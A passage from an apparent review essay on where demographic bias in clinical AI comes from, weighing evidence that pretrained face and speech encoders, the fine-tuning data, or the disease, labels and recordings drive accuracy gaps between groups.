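A yellow square is artificial, so the researchers repeated the test with more natural biases. In one case, people appeared in the pretraining pictures of dogs but never in those of cats. In another, closer to clinical work, the model estimated age from faces. Its pretraining data had 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women, and the model learned to judge men as old and women as young.

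| Bias in pretraining | New training data | Encoder frozen | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Survived | Survived, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares at random | Partly survived | Removed |
| People with dogs, never with cats | No people | Survived | Survived |
| Men old, women young | Young and old women only | Survived | Survived |
| Men old, women young | Equal numbers of young and old men and women | Survived | Survived |

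The last row is the most worrying for clinical teams. The new data contained 10,000 faces, as many as were used in pretraining, and was perfectly balanced by age and sex. Few clinical datasets are that large or that balanced. Even so, accuracy varied more by sex in the adapted model than in a comparison model pretrained on balanced faces.

Salman and colleagues also found biases they had not planted. A standard ImageNet model associates round yellow shapes with tennis balls and wire patterns with chain-link fences. After they adapted it to a dataset with neither category, adding these patterns to the test images still skewed its predictions. A model trained from scratch on the new dataset was unaffected.

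Most of these experiments used one fairly small network, ResNet-18, and several other designs were more resistant to the yellow square when all their weights were fine-tuned. All the biases were spurious correlations, so the experiments don't show whether data from a few hundred patients could teach an encoder the features it lacks because of underrepresentation. Wang and Russakovsky dispute the more pessimistic conclusion, since well-chosen fine-tuning data could overwrite much of the pretrained bias in their experiments. Some of the disagreement may be due to which layers each team froze.

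The amount of fine-tuning data probably matters as well. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, measured how similarly six image models represented pictures of women or men and pictures of objects such as cars and surfboards. They ranked these similarities before and after fine-tuning and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order did not change. For CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million images from the web, the correlation was 0.87 after fine-tuning on a dataset of about 200,000 images and 0.65 after fine-tuning on one with over nine million. The correlation was lower with the larger dataset for five of the six models.

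The comparison is rough, because the researchers used different test pictures for the two datasets, and a stable ranking can preserve harmless associations too. But even the smaller dataset is more than ten times the size of GestaltMatcher's collection of patient photographs. If the trend holds for datasets that small, clinical fine-tuning would leave more of the pretrained associations in place.

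### Pleasant and unpleasant voices

Some evidence for speech concerns how models associate groups of speakers with emotions. Slaughter and colleagues developed the Speech Embedding Association Test, which measures whether an encoder places one group's voices closer than another's to speech that listeners find pleasant.

The test needs four sets of recordings. X and Y come from the two groups, for example younger and older speakers. A contains speech that listeners rated as emotionally positive, and B contains speech that they rated as negative. The encoder turns each recording into an embedding. For each embedding w from X or Y, the first step is to calculate

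s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so s(w) is positive if the voice lies closer to pleasant speech. The effect size compares the two groups:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. X contains the group that people tend to favour in psychological tests, so a positive d means that the encoder favours the same group.

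Each of 16 encoders from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper families was tested on six pairs of groups, for a total of 96 tests. The effect was positive in 79 of them. At least 14 of the 16 encoders placed pleasant speech closer to younger speakers than to older ones, to American accents than to Korean ones, to women than to men, to white Americans than to African Americans, and to speakers without a disability than to speakers with dysarthria. Only six encoders favoured human voices over synthetic ones. After a strict correction for multiple tests, 46 of the 96 results remained statistically significant.

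Age and dysarthria matter most for clinical use. A depression screening model built on such an encoder could score older people, or people with slurred speech from Parkinson's disease, as sadder than they are.

To find out whether the associations reach later models, Slaughter and colleagues trained models on the embeddings to predict how positive a speaker sounds. In 66 of the 96 tests (69%), the group that the encoder placed closer to pleasant speech also received the more positive predictions. Chance would give about 48.

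That is evidence of transfer, but weaker than it looks. The 96 tests are not independent, because they reuse the same six sets of speakers and many of the encoders share training data. The recordings that define pleasant and unpleasant speech in the test were also among the 1,800 used to train the emotion models, and this overlap produces some of the agreement. Half is the right baseline only if the results don't favour one group overall, and the encoders favoured the first group in 82% of the tests. If the emotion models had favoured it in 75%, the two would agree about 66% of the time even if each encoder's result were unrelated to that of its own emotion model.

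The association might also lie in the sound itself. If older voices share acoustic properties with sad ones, any reasonable description of the audio would show it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, checked this by applying the same test to conventional acoustic measurements, such as spectrograms, which involve no pretraining. In the comparison of American and Korean accents, effects ranged from −0.12 to 0.13 for these measurements and from 0.21 to 0.69 for ten pretrained encoders. For sex, most of the encoders had large effects, up to 1.33, while the highest for a conventional measurement was 0.50. For age, the results for encoders and conventional measurements overlapped more.

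Lin and colleagues also followed encoders through pretraining. The effect usually became positive within the first 30,000 to 60,000 of roughly 400,000 training steps, whatever its starting value, and tended to be larger later. All these encoders learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks. Pretraining therefore seems to create or strengthen the associations, although nobody has shown which recordings are responsible.

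The associations also did not appear to hold in tests that Slaughter and colleagues ran with British speech. And an encoder that associates a group of speakers with unpleasantness does not necessarily perform poorly on that group. For example, it could place older voices near sad ones and still capture every detail needed for a dementia test.

### Gaps from the first layer onwards

*Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026) examines accuracy in eight pretrained encoders, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and Whisper, before they are adapted to a task. The researchers kept the encoders frozen and trained two linear probes at every layer, one to transcribe speech and one to identify the speaker. They chose linear probes because these have few weights and so little room to learn biases of their own, which means an unequal result should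 reflect the embeddings.

The researchers used two datasets designed for measuring bias in speech recognition. The Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset has 166 hours of speech from 1,038 people, with information on age, gender, American regional dialect and whether English is their native language. Fair-speech, which also records ethnicity, has 56 hours from 593 people. Fair-speech doesn't identify individual speakers, so the speaker identification tests used only Sonos. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

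They defined a group's relative error as the difference from the overall average:

relative error of a group = average error for the group − average error for everyone

The bias for a trait, such as age, is the average size of these differences, ignoring their signs:

bias for a trait = average of |relative error| over the trait's groups

Suppose three quarters of the recordings are of native speakers, with a word error rate of 18%, and the rest are of non-native speakers, with a rate of 26%. The overall rate is then 20%, the relative errors are −2 and +6 percentage points, and the bias is 4 points.

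Performance gaps appeared at the first layer of every encoder, for both tasks. Transcription was worst for children and non-native speakers, and speaker identification was worst for children and women. Children aged 9 to 16 had the highest errors on both tasks, and adults over 42 had the lowest. The result for adults over 42 offers memory clinics limited reassurance, because Sonos puts speakers aged 55 to 100 in a single category.

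For speaker identification, the layers with the fewest errors also had the smallest gaps, but for transcription, the gaps were close to their largest in the layers that transcribed best. Part of the increase from the early layers is arithmetic, because when a layer gets nearly every word wrong for everyone, a gap can open only as some groups' errors fall. Still, a clinical team that needs to know which words a patient said would probably use embeddings from those upper layers and so get the larger gaps.

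The researchers then fine-tuned the encoders to transcribe English recordings from Common Voice, once in the ordinary way and once with a fairness method that trains the middle layers to keep information about the speaker and the later layers to discard it. Both versions transcribed better overall, especially from the later layers, but the gaps between groups barely changed. Herron and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes the bias and that it is hard to remove by fine-tuning.

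This is the most direct evidence for the pretraining view in speech, because the gaps appear in the encoder before any clinical data are involved. However, the experiment tested only one fairness method and ordinary Common Voice data, which were not selected to include more children or non-native speakers. Fine-tuning on data chosen for the disadvantaged groups might still help. Transcription is also a different task from diagnosis, so the results may not carry over to clinical models.

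### Noisy embeddings or shifted ones

An encoder could serve a group badly in two ways. It might consistently place the group's vowels in a different spot from everyone else's. A clinical model trained mostly on other people would then misread them, but it could learn the right spot from more examples of that group. Or the encoder might scatter the group's vowels widely around the usual spot, where they overlap with other sounds, and extra examples would help much less.

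Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, tried to tell these apart using phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. They used speech from 951 people in the Sonos dataset and six encoders they had fine-tuned for transcription. In one experiment, they trained probes to recognise phonemes using only one group's speech and compared them with probes trained on the same number of speakers from a balanced mixture. If a group's sounds are shifted, a probe trained on that group alone should recognise them better.

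Training probes on similar speakers helped some groups slightly. Asian, Latino and native speakers of American English all did best with such probes at many layers. But probes trained only on children did not work better for children, and in the layers that recognised phonemes well, the same groups did better whichever group the probe was trained on. With balanced training, the best and worst groups differed by 2.7% to 4.2% for age and 4.5% to 7.7% for dialect, depending on the encoder. Gender made less than 1% difference.

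In a second experiment, the researchers measured scatter directly. For each speaker, they took 30 examples of a phoneme and calculated the distance from each to its three nearest neighbours. Distances were larger for children than for adults and larger for African American than for white speakers, although ethnicity was recorded for only 98 people. Recognition was also less accurate for groups with more scatter. The fairness method changed neither the scatter nor the benefit of training on a single group.

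Herron and colleagues conclude that both kinds of error occur but that scatter is probably the greater obstacle. This would explain why the fairness method failed, since it is meant to remove information about the speaker and does not make the sounds more consistent. Some of the scatter may come from the software that marked where each phoneme begins and ends, which could be less accurate for some groups.

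### The French encoder

One result from the layer-by-layer study is hard to explain if unequal performance is set during pretraining. One of the eight encoders was pretrained only on 7,000 hours of French. When Herron and colleagues tested it on English, it showed broadly the same pattern as the others, including larger errors for non-native speakers in the layers that transcribed best. A multilingual encoder also showed this pattern.

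The mix of speakers in the pretraining data does not offer a simple explanation for the gap. If the gap came from including too few non-native speakers of English, the French encoder should not have it, because its pretraining data included no native speakers of English either. Yet the French encoder mostly showed the same gap, with a few exceptions. On Sonos, it was the only encoder without a significant relationship between transcription error and bias for American dialects. On Fair-speech, it did not show that relationship for age or native language, but neither did the WavLM encoders.

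The probe may also contribute to the unequal performance. It learned to transcribe from Sonos, and if most of that speech came from native speakers, it might have favoured them regardless of the encoder. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in the phoneme experiments, changing whose speech the probe was trained on barely changed which groups did best.

The French result is much stronger evidence against the mix of accents as the cause than against the mix of ages, because a French corpus may contain as few children as an English one. If so, that shortage would give both encoders the same gap.

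The researchers think some groups' speech is probably harder for an encoder to model, whatever data it was pretrained on. An earlier experiment by Meng and colleagues suggests something similar. Lin and colleagues report that the speech encoders in that experiment did not need a gender-balanced corpus to perform at their best, but did better after pretraining on slower speech.

If this is right, the gaps are already in the embeddings that a clinical team downloads, but adding more speakers from the affected groups to the pretraining data might not close them. It also means speech and face encoders may differ in this respect, since leaving a racial group out of a face collection clearly did harm.

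Herron and colleagues suggest studying properties of individual speakers, such as speech rhythm or strength of dialect, instead of broad group labels. Parkinson's disease and dementia can also change speech rhythm. An encoder that handles unusual rhythms poorly might therefore produce noisy embeddings for patients from every group, and even noisier ones for patients whose speech it already captured badly before they became ill.

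## The view that the clinical training data matter more

Researchers who emphasize the clinical data think that adapting an encoder can overwrite what it learned in pretraining. If so, a hospital could build a fair tool on a biased encoder by carefully choosing which patients the model learns from. The best evidence comes from celebrity photographs and supports the narrower claim that adaptation data can override the encoder's bias if they are plentiful and don't repeat it.

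### An encoder trained to tell men from women

To build a badly biased encoder, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network only to tell men from women in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs labelled for features such as hair colour. For comparison, they trained three other encoders to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each encoder to detect one of 11 other features, using 1,024 photographs.

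They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false-positive rate, the share of people without a feature whom the model wrongly flags. In a medical test, this would be a gap in false alarms among healthy people. For seven of the 11 features, the gender-trained encoder led to no more bias than the worst comparison encoder, but it led to more for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags).

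One thing that set these four apart was how closely the feature went with gender in the fine-tuning photographs:

correlation level = women with the feature / (women with the feature + men with the feature)

In a dataset with equal numbers of women and men, a level of 50% means that the feature contains no information about gender. The further the level is from 50%, the more a model can improve its guesses by using gender.

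The gender-trained encoder also caused more bias when the feature was harder to see and when its correlation with gender was stronger. To compare a feature's visibility with that of gender, the researchers trained a model on photographs in which the two always occurred together, then tested it on photographs in which they didn't, to find out which one it had learned. Eyeglasses are easier to see by this measure than a slightly open mouth. The effects of visibility and correlation were both statistically significant, but the estimates rest on only 22 observations and have wide confidence intervals.

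The encoder's effect on bias depended heavily on the number of fine-tuning photographs. For earrings, the gender-trained encoder and the comparison encoder led to about the same bias once there were around 512 photographs. For eyebags, which are harder to see and were more closely tied to gender, this took about 4,096. Training a network from scratch avoided the encoder's bias, but the result was much less accurate when there were few photographs.

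More fine-tuning data did not always reduce inherited bias. In a test on photographs of everyday scenes, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned encoders on images whose objects strongly predicted the gender of the people in them. Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between a gender-trained encoder and a neutral one. They suspect that the new data were so skewed that keeping the old association helped the model. A memory clinic whose recordings link dementia with women could have the same problem, however many people it records.

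### Repairing the data for eyebags

The researchers next tested whether better fine-tuning data could reduce the bias. They set the correlation level for eyebags at 20%, so that four out of five people with eyebags were men. They kept that level in the test photographs but changed it in the fine-tuning data, either by swapping in other photographs or by giving some existing ones more weight.

| Women among people with eyebags in the fine-tuning data | Method | AUC | Gap in false-positive rate |
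|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No change | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | Other photographs | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | Other photographs | 0.85 | 5 points |
| 30% | Reweighting | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | Reweighting | 0.86 | 17 points |

At first, the model wrongly flagged men far more often than women. Raising the level from 20% to 30% cut the gap from 0.46 to 0.27 without lowering the AUC, and raising it to 40% nearly closed the gap but slightly lowered accuracy. With only 128 photographs, larger changes were needed.

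This is a strong result for anyone who controls the fine-tuning data, but it is weaker evidence about inherited bias than it seems. The encoder in these rows was MoCo, a general-purpose image model, not the one trained to tell men from women. The fine-tuning data were also skewed from the start, so much of the 46-point gap may have come from them. In that case, correcting the data removed a bias the data had introduced. The convergence at 512 and 4,096 photographs is better evidence that fine-tuning can override an encoder, because that comparison used different encoders with the same fine-tuning data.

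Frozen layers can't fully explain why Salman and colleagues were more pessimistic, because the link between age and sex in their study remained after they fine-tuned every weight on balanced data.

### A kind of face missing from pretraining

To study underrepresentation, Wang and Russakovsky split each target category into two subtypes, such as blond and brown for light hair. They pretrained one encoder to recognise only the first subtype and another to recognise only the second, then fine-tuned both to recognise the whole category. They did this for 12 pairs of subtypes.

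With 128 fine-tuning photographs, split evenly between the subtypes, AUC on the second subtype was 0.124 lower for the encoder that had not learned that subtype than for the encoder that had. With 1,024 photographs, the difference shrank to 0.036. Gaps in what an encoder has learned therefore matter most when fine-tuning data are scarce, as they usually are in medicine.

Next, the researchers made the second subtype rare, at 10% of the positive examples, and tested how many more examples would make up for the weaker encoder. Raising the weaker encoder's share to 30% was enough in six of the 12 cases with 128 photographs and in eight with 1,024. The better encoder still had only 10%, and might have outperformed the weaker one again if it had also been given 30%. Extra examples can therefore compensate for poor pretraining, but good pretraining may still help.

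They found a larger effect with household objects from around the world. An encoder pretrained mostly on photographs from richer countries had a top-5 accuracy of 8.4%, against 13.1% for one pretrained on a more diverse collection. Each was fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of which came from the diverse test collection. When the researchers doubled that share to 20%, or about 26 images, the first encoder reached 21.7%. All these accuracies are low, but taking about 13 more images from the test collection improved accuracy more than replacing the encoder did.

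### Speech encoders pretrained on different gender mixes

If adaptation data matter more than pretraining data, changing who is in the pretraining data should have little effect on later models. Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) tested this for gender in *Don't Speak Too Fast*. They pretrained two small speech encoders on 100 hours of audiobooks in seven gender mixes, from all women to all men, and drew three random samples for most mixes. They then trained simple linear models on the embeddings for five tasks, including recognising phonemes, speakers and emotions.

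Pretraining on gender-balanced speech generally gave the best results, but most skewed mixes did nearly as well. The all-male and all-female mixes usually did worst, and adding a small amount of speech from the other gender raised performance to about the balanced level, sometimes above it.

Those are averages over all speakers. Meng and colleagues also separated the test results by gender. With both encoders, speaker identification was much less accurate for the gender that was scarce in pretraining. The same was true of phoneme recognition with one encoder, but emotion recognition was hardly affected. Including 10% to 20% women's speech in the pretraining data was enough to close the accuracy gap between women and men.

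By that standard, few speech encoders are likely to have been pretrained with a serious shortage of either gender, because the audiobook and celebrity collections both have far more than 20% women. Children and people with slurred speech probably make up far less than 10% of the data, and the experiment provides no evidence that underrepresenting them is harmless. The experiment's encoders were also weak by modern standards, getting about half of the phonemes wrong even after balanced pretraining.

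Researchers later pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models on speech from only women or only men. When fine-tuned for transcription, these models did worse overall than one pretrained on a balance of both, but the relative difference between women's and men's results changed little. When the encoders were used only to extract features, the balanced model did not always do best.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared the two influences on a larger scale in *Emo-bias*. They trained 96 classifiers, pairing each of 15 pretrained speech encoders and one conventional acoustic measurement with each of six emotion datasets. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only if a model finds most examples of an emotion and rarely reports it wrongly.

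On a dataset of Mandarin podcasts, F1 for happy speech was about 29 points higher for women, and F1 for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. The pattern was nearly the same across encoders. On English podcasts labelled with the same emotions, the gaps were only about one and three points. Much of the Mandarin gap also appeared without pretraining. The average gap across emotions was 7.6 points with the conventional measurement and 8.4 to 11.3 points with the pretrained encoders.

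On the English podcasts, though, the conventional measurement had an average gender gap of 0.7 points, while the encoders had gaps of 2.9 to 4.7. The researchers attribute the conventional measurement's small gaps to its low accuracy, since a classifier that rarely recognises an emotion in anyone can't favour one gender by much. The encoders may still have an effect.

*Emo-bias* also tested whether encoders that place women's voices closer to pleasant speech produce classifiers with a matching bias. The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, with no consistent direction. This contradicts Slaughter and colleagues, who used the same embedding test and reported that the bias does transfer. *Emo-bias* suggests that the amount of training data may explain the disagreement, because each of its classifiers was trained on at least 4,000 recordings, more than twice as many as the earlier emotion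 models. Most clinical speech datasets are smaller than the training sets in either study.

### Face encoders pretrained on different mixes

Leaving a group out of face training data clearly does harm, but equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* reports 42 training runs with different proportions of men and women. The researchers first used a classifier to estimate gender in a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. It labelled 59,563 people as men and 22,499 as women, which is further reason to doubt the claim that women make up three quarters of MS-Celeb-1M.

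The table gives results for one training method on photographs of white people. The training sets are the same size. Accuracy is the share of same-person pairs that the encoder accepts at a threshold that also accepts one in 100,000 different-person pairs.

| Women in the training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.1% | 81.5% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 88.7% |
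| 75% | 93.1% | 89.4% |
| 100% | 76.9% | 90.5% |

As with speech, the first examples of a missing group help most. Increasing men's share of the training data from zero to 25% raised accuracy for men by 16 points, and increasing it from 25% to 50% added little more than one point. But women remained harder to recognise even when they made up three quarters of the training data, so something other than their share of the data contributed to the gap.

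Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested how the racial mix of training data affects accuracy for each racial group. They trained ArcFace encoders on 89 mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. A mix of 30% African faces and 23.3% each of Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces gave more even accuracy across the groups than equal shares did, with the same average of about 75%. The most even results came from training on 25% African and 75% Asian faces, with no Caucasian or Indian faces.

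When Kolla and Savadamuthu left out Caucasian faces, accuracy was about as even across groups as when they trained on all four, but it was lower for every group. Their results also differ from those of Gwilliam and colleagues, who found that training on African faces alone caused less bias than balanced training. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy across groups was 4.7 points with African faces alone and 1.1 with the balanced data. Both teams drew on the same collection, but Kolla and Savadamuthu used far more photographs and their encoders were much more accurate, so the advantage of African-only training may be limited to weak encoders.

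Counting the people in each group also misses differences between their photographs. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces, but not African or Caucasian faces, filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs. An encoder trained on a skewed collection can also still work well for a minority. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) found that an encoder pretrained on VGGFace2 distinguished between African Americans at least as well as between white people.

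None of these experiments shows that patient data can override the encoder, because the researchers tested face recognition directly and never adapted the encoders to another task.

### When the mix of patients matters

Research on medical images gives mixed support for choosing patients carefully. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They varied one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images fixed. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its fine-tuning data included only older patients or none. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when that source was missing from the fine-tuning data.

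A group's scarcity in the first round of training did not reliably predict whether extra examples would help it, and neither did poor initial performance. Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how far apart the encoder places the groups. Take patients with the same diagnosis from two groups, and let ε be the largest possible difference between the groups in the probability that an embedding falls in any given region. If two clinical models use the same frozen encoder but different mixes of patients, then for each group

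|accuracy in model 1 − accuracy in model 2| ≤ 2ε + |overall accuracy of model 1 − overall accuracy of model 2|

If ε is 0.02 and the two models are equally accurate overall, changing the mix of patients can change a group's accuracy by at most four percentage points. If ε is 0.17, the limit is 34 points, which rules out very little. The formula gives only an upper limit, but in the experiments, accuracy tended to depend more on a group's share of the data when the groups were further apart.

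The researchers then adapted two large radiology encoders, each pretrained on over a million images. Balancing the patients by gender or race had little effect, so a hospital would probably gain little by spending its budget on recruiting equal numbers of men and women for such a model. Balancing by the type of X-ray procedure or the angle of view raised average accuracy across groups by two or three points.

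Faces may be different. Kolla and Savadamuthu found that their encoders grouped faces by race most strongly when those races were missing from pretraining. If encoders also separate patients with the same syndrome in this way, the ancestry of the patients used for fine-tuning should matter a lot. An ancestry experiment in genetics is the closest test of this.

Work on models that combine images and text gives this view more support. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They froze each one and used more than half a million captioned images, plus question-answering data, to train a small network connecting it to a frozen language model. They calculated 28 correlations between bias in the CLIP versions and bias in the finished models, and none was statistically significant.

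The connecting networks had made the encoders' outputs nearly interchangeable. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. So enough training data can override an encoder even when its weights stay fixed. However, with only ten encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest was 0.61, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Clinical teams also rarely have half a million examples.

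An experiment with text shows how far the adaptation data can shift a bias. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) describes fine-tuning the same multilingual language model on different Bengali datasets to judge whether a sentence was positive. After training on four of the datasets, the model consistently rated sentences about women more positively, but after training on 13 others it favoured men.

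Results for speech in 2026 are less encouraging. The layer-by-layer study by Herron and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary recordings barely changed the gaps. Herron, Rossato and colleagues found the same patterns across groups in encoders with and without fine-tuning for transcription. Neither team tested the kind of repair that Wang and Russakovsky recommend.

*The Voice of Equity* (2026) compares two models for detecting cognitive impairment from speech. Both were trained on the same multilingual clinical dataset, but they had different gaps between groups, which suggests that the clinical data alone don't determine the gaps. The researchers credit the steadier results of the Whisper-based model partly to its pretraining on transcribed speech in many languages, although the models also differ in design.

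### From celebrities to patients

A diagnosis of early dementia can take months and still be wrong, whereas anyone can label a photograph for blond hair or earrings in a second and usually be right. Rebalancing the data won't correct labels that are less accurate for one group. The signs of disease are also often subtle. In Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, the encoder's bias most affected the features that were hard to see, which suggests that many clinical tasks would be more vulnerable to it than the average feature labeled in celebrity photographs.

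Clinical datasets are also often too small. In Eyebags, the choice of encoder stopped mattering only at about 4,096 photographs, and even the 1,024 in the main experiments would be a lot for many clinical teams. The dementia dataset in *SpeechDx* has 237 people for training, which is closer to the experiments with 128 photographs, where the repair for underrepresentation worked in only half the cases. Those experiments also retrained every weight of the encoder, which a team with so few patients may avoid.

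Changing the mix is harder with patients too. Suppose 24 of those 237 people, about 10%, belong to an underrepresented group. To raise their share to 30% without changing the total, the team would have to replace 47 of the other patients with people from that group. Dropping other patients without replacing them would leave only 80 people. Reweighting would keep everyone, but each of the 24 would have to count almost four times as much as anyone else, so the model could learn the quirks of those 24 voices. For many genetic disorders, even reweighting is not feasible, because databases hold only a handful of patients and perhaps none from the missing group.

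## The view that much of the gap comes from the disease, the labels or the recording

A team with plenty of patients from every group could still end up with a model that performs worse for some groups, because the disease, the labels or the recordings differ between them. The best evidence for such causes comes from gaps in clinical models that use no pretrained encoder.

### A gap without a pretrained encoder

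Parkinson's disease can make speech quiet, monotonous and imprecise. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect the disease equally well in men and women from recordings of a held "aah". Each dataset had equal numbers of men and women, and of patients and healthy people, so a shortage of one sex among the clinical recordings can't explain a gap.

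The researchers described each recording in five ways. Three came from frozen pretrained encoders (WavLM, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0). The other two involved no pretraining and were the voice's energy in 80 frequency bands and a set of 6,373 handcrafted features, such as pitch and small irregularities in it. The researchers used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for the handcrafted features and the same type of neural network for each of the other four.

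The largest dataset had 690 recordings from mPower, a study in which volunteers recorded themselves on their iPhones. The table gives F1 scores, and random guessing would score about 50.

| Description of the voice | Pretrained? | F1 for men | F1 for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | Yes | 53.7 | 83.1 |
| Whisper | Yes | 56.0 | 76.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Yes | 49.3 | 60.8 |
| Spectral measurement | No | 43.3 | 82.6 |
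| Handcrafted features | No | 46.8 | 85.0 |

All five scores for women were significantly above chance, and none of the scores for men were. The two largest gaps, of 39 and 38 points, came from the spectral and handcrafted features, which don't use a pretrained encoder. If pretraining were the main cause, those gaps should have been smaller than the encoders' gaps. Something about the disease, the diagnoses or the recordings must have made the women easier to classify, and the encoders received the same recordings.

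Pretraining could still have changed the size of the gap. The gap was smaller with wav2vec 2.0, at 11 points, mainly because that encoder did much worse for women rather than better for men. Dementia researchers have begun to make similar comparisons, as in *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026).

Age may explain much of the Parkinson's result. In the largest dataset, the women averaged 51 years old and the men 44. Akhaddar and colleagues give ages by sex but not by diagnosis, so the women with Parkinson's may have been considerably older than the healthy women. A ten-year difference between these two groups would fit the published averages and spread. If so, a model could do well on women partly by detecting age. *Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity* cites earlier evidence that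 ignoring age, sex and other illnesses can substantially distort results on mPower data.

A second mPower dataset had 452 recordings of people aged 50 to 70, with the same average age for men and women. On this dataset, WavLM's gap was 9 points instead of 29. The score for men was about the same, at 52, but the score for women was 61 instead of 83. This would be expected if age had helped the model classify women in the larger dataset, although having fewer recordings may also have mattered.

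WavLM did no better than chance for either sex on two sets of 100 recordings, one from mPower and one from a Colombian clinic. Other researchers have detected Parkinson's from the Colombian recordings, so the small sample may not fully explain the result. On 100 recordings from Quebec, WavLM scored 65 for women, which was above chance, and 58 for men, which was not.

The researchers used only WavLM for these comparisons, so nobody knows whether the handcrafted features would still produce a gap between men and women of the same age. The study's best evidence against pretraining as the cause comes from the dataset with the least control over age.

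Akhaddar and colleagues also report that models trained on one sex failed to generalise to the other. But these models had half as much training data, and they didn't beat chance even on the sex they were trained on. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that men and women need separate models.

### Different symptoms in men and women

Parkinson's may affect men's and women's speech differently. Rogers, Mournet and colleagues (2026) recorded 104 patients and 44 healthy people in Paris for *Striatal network dysfunction underlying speech impairment in early Parkinson's disease*. Patients of both sexes spoke more monotonously than healthy people, but articulation was clearly worse only in men. On the articulation scale, where higher is worse, male patients averaged 0.57 and healthy men 0.39, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for women.

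This suggests that Parkinson's should be easier to hear in men, which seems to contradict the mPower result. The speech tasks may explain the difference. Rogers and colleagues recorded reading, conversation and repeated syllables as well as held vowels. A held vowel has no consonants, so it reveals little about articulation, and their measures from held vowels did not differ significantly between patients and healthy people. A test that uses only a held vowel may therefore miss the symptom that best distinguishes male patients, whoever is in the training data.

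The biological explanation has weaknesses too. The men in Paris had more severe movement symptoms than the women, so some of the difference may reflect severity. The articulation score also comes from a classifier, which may work better for men.

Earlier studies disagree about which sex is easier to classify. According to Akhaddar and colleagues, Jeancolas and colleagues found an error rate of 22% for men and 30% to 39% for women, which they attributed to men's voices varying less from person to person. Rusz and colleagues found an AUC of 0.93 for women and 0.86 for men. Differences in patients, speech tasks and features could easily cause this reversal, but a fixed weakness in a pretrained encoder would not, especially as several of these studies used conventional features.

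Related diseases show similar differences. *Speech impairment in a large sample of patients with multiple system atrophy* examined a rarer brain disease that can resemble Parkinson's. Women with the disease had worse voice quality and more tremor, while men repeated syllables more slowly and varied more in loudness. A model would probably do better for women if it relied on voice quality and better for men if it relied on syllable speed.

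### When the label is wrong

If diagnoses or questionnaire results are less accurate for one group, a model can appear biased when it is not.

Suppose a model flags 80% of depressed people and 10% of healthy people in both groups. In group A, everyone labelled depressed really is depressed. In group B, one in five people with that label is healthy. The measured sensitivity is 80% in group A, but in group B it is

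0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%

The labels alone create a gap of 14 percentage points. Wrong labels can also hide a real gap. If doctors often miss a disease in women, a model that learns from their diagnoses may miss the same cases and still look accurate when researchers test it against other diagnoses with the same errors.

Many labels in this field are self-reported. *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity* explains that mPower volunteers reported in a survey whether a professional had diagnosed them with Parkinson's. In *Factors associated with self-perceived speech impairment in de novo Parkinson's disease*, newly diagnosed men reported more speech problems than women, although an earlier study had found no sex difference in acoustic voice quality. The paper warns that people's perception of their speech is very different from acoustic measurements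 of it.

Checking labels against expert opinion can catch errors only in the cases the experts review. Weisenburger, Mullarkey and Labrada (2024) tested the Aiberry model, which estimates the severity of depression from spoken answers to an automated interview. They found no difference in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity. In 90% of cases, the model agreed either with the person's own report or, where it contradicted that report, with a clinical expert. This measure counts a case as a success even if the model and the person's report are both wrong in the same way. If one group tends to under-report depression, the model could miss people in that group without lowering its score.

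### Anxiety in public speakers

Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, tested models of anxiety and depression that used only conventional acoustic features. Pretraining therefore cannot have caused any gaps they found.

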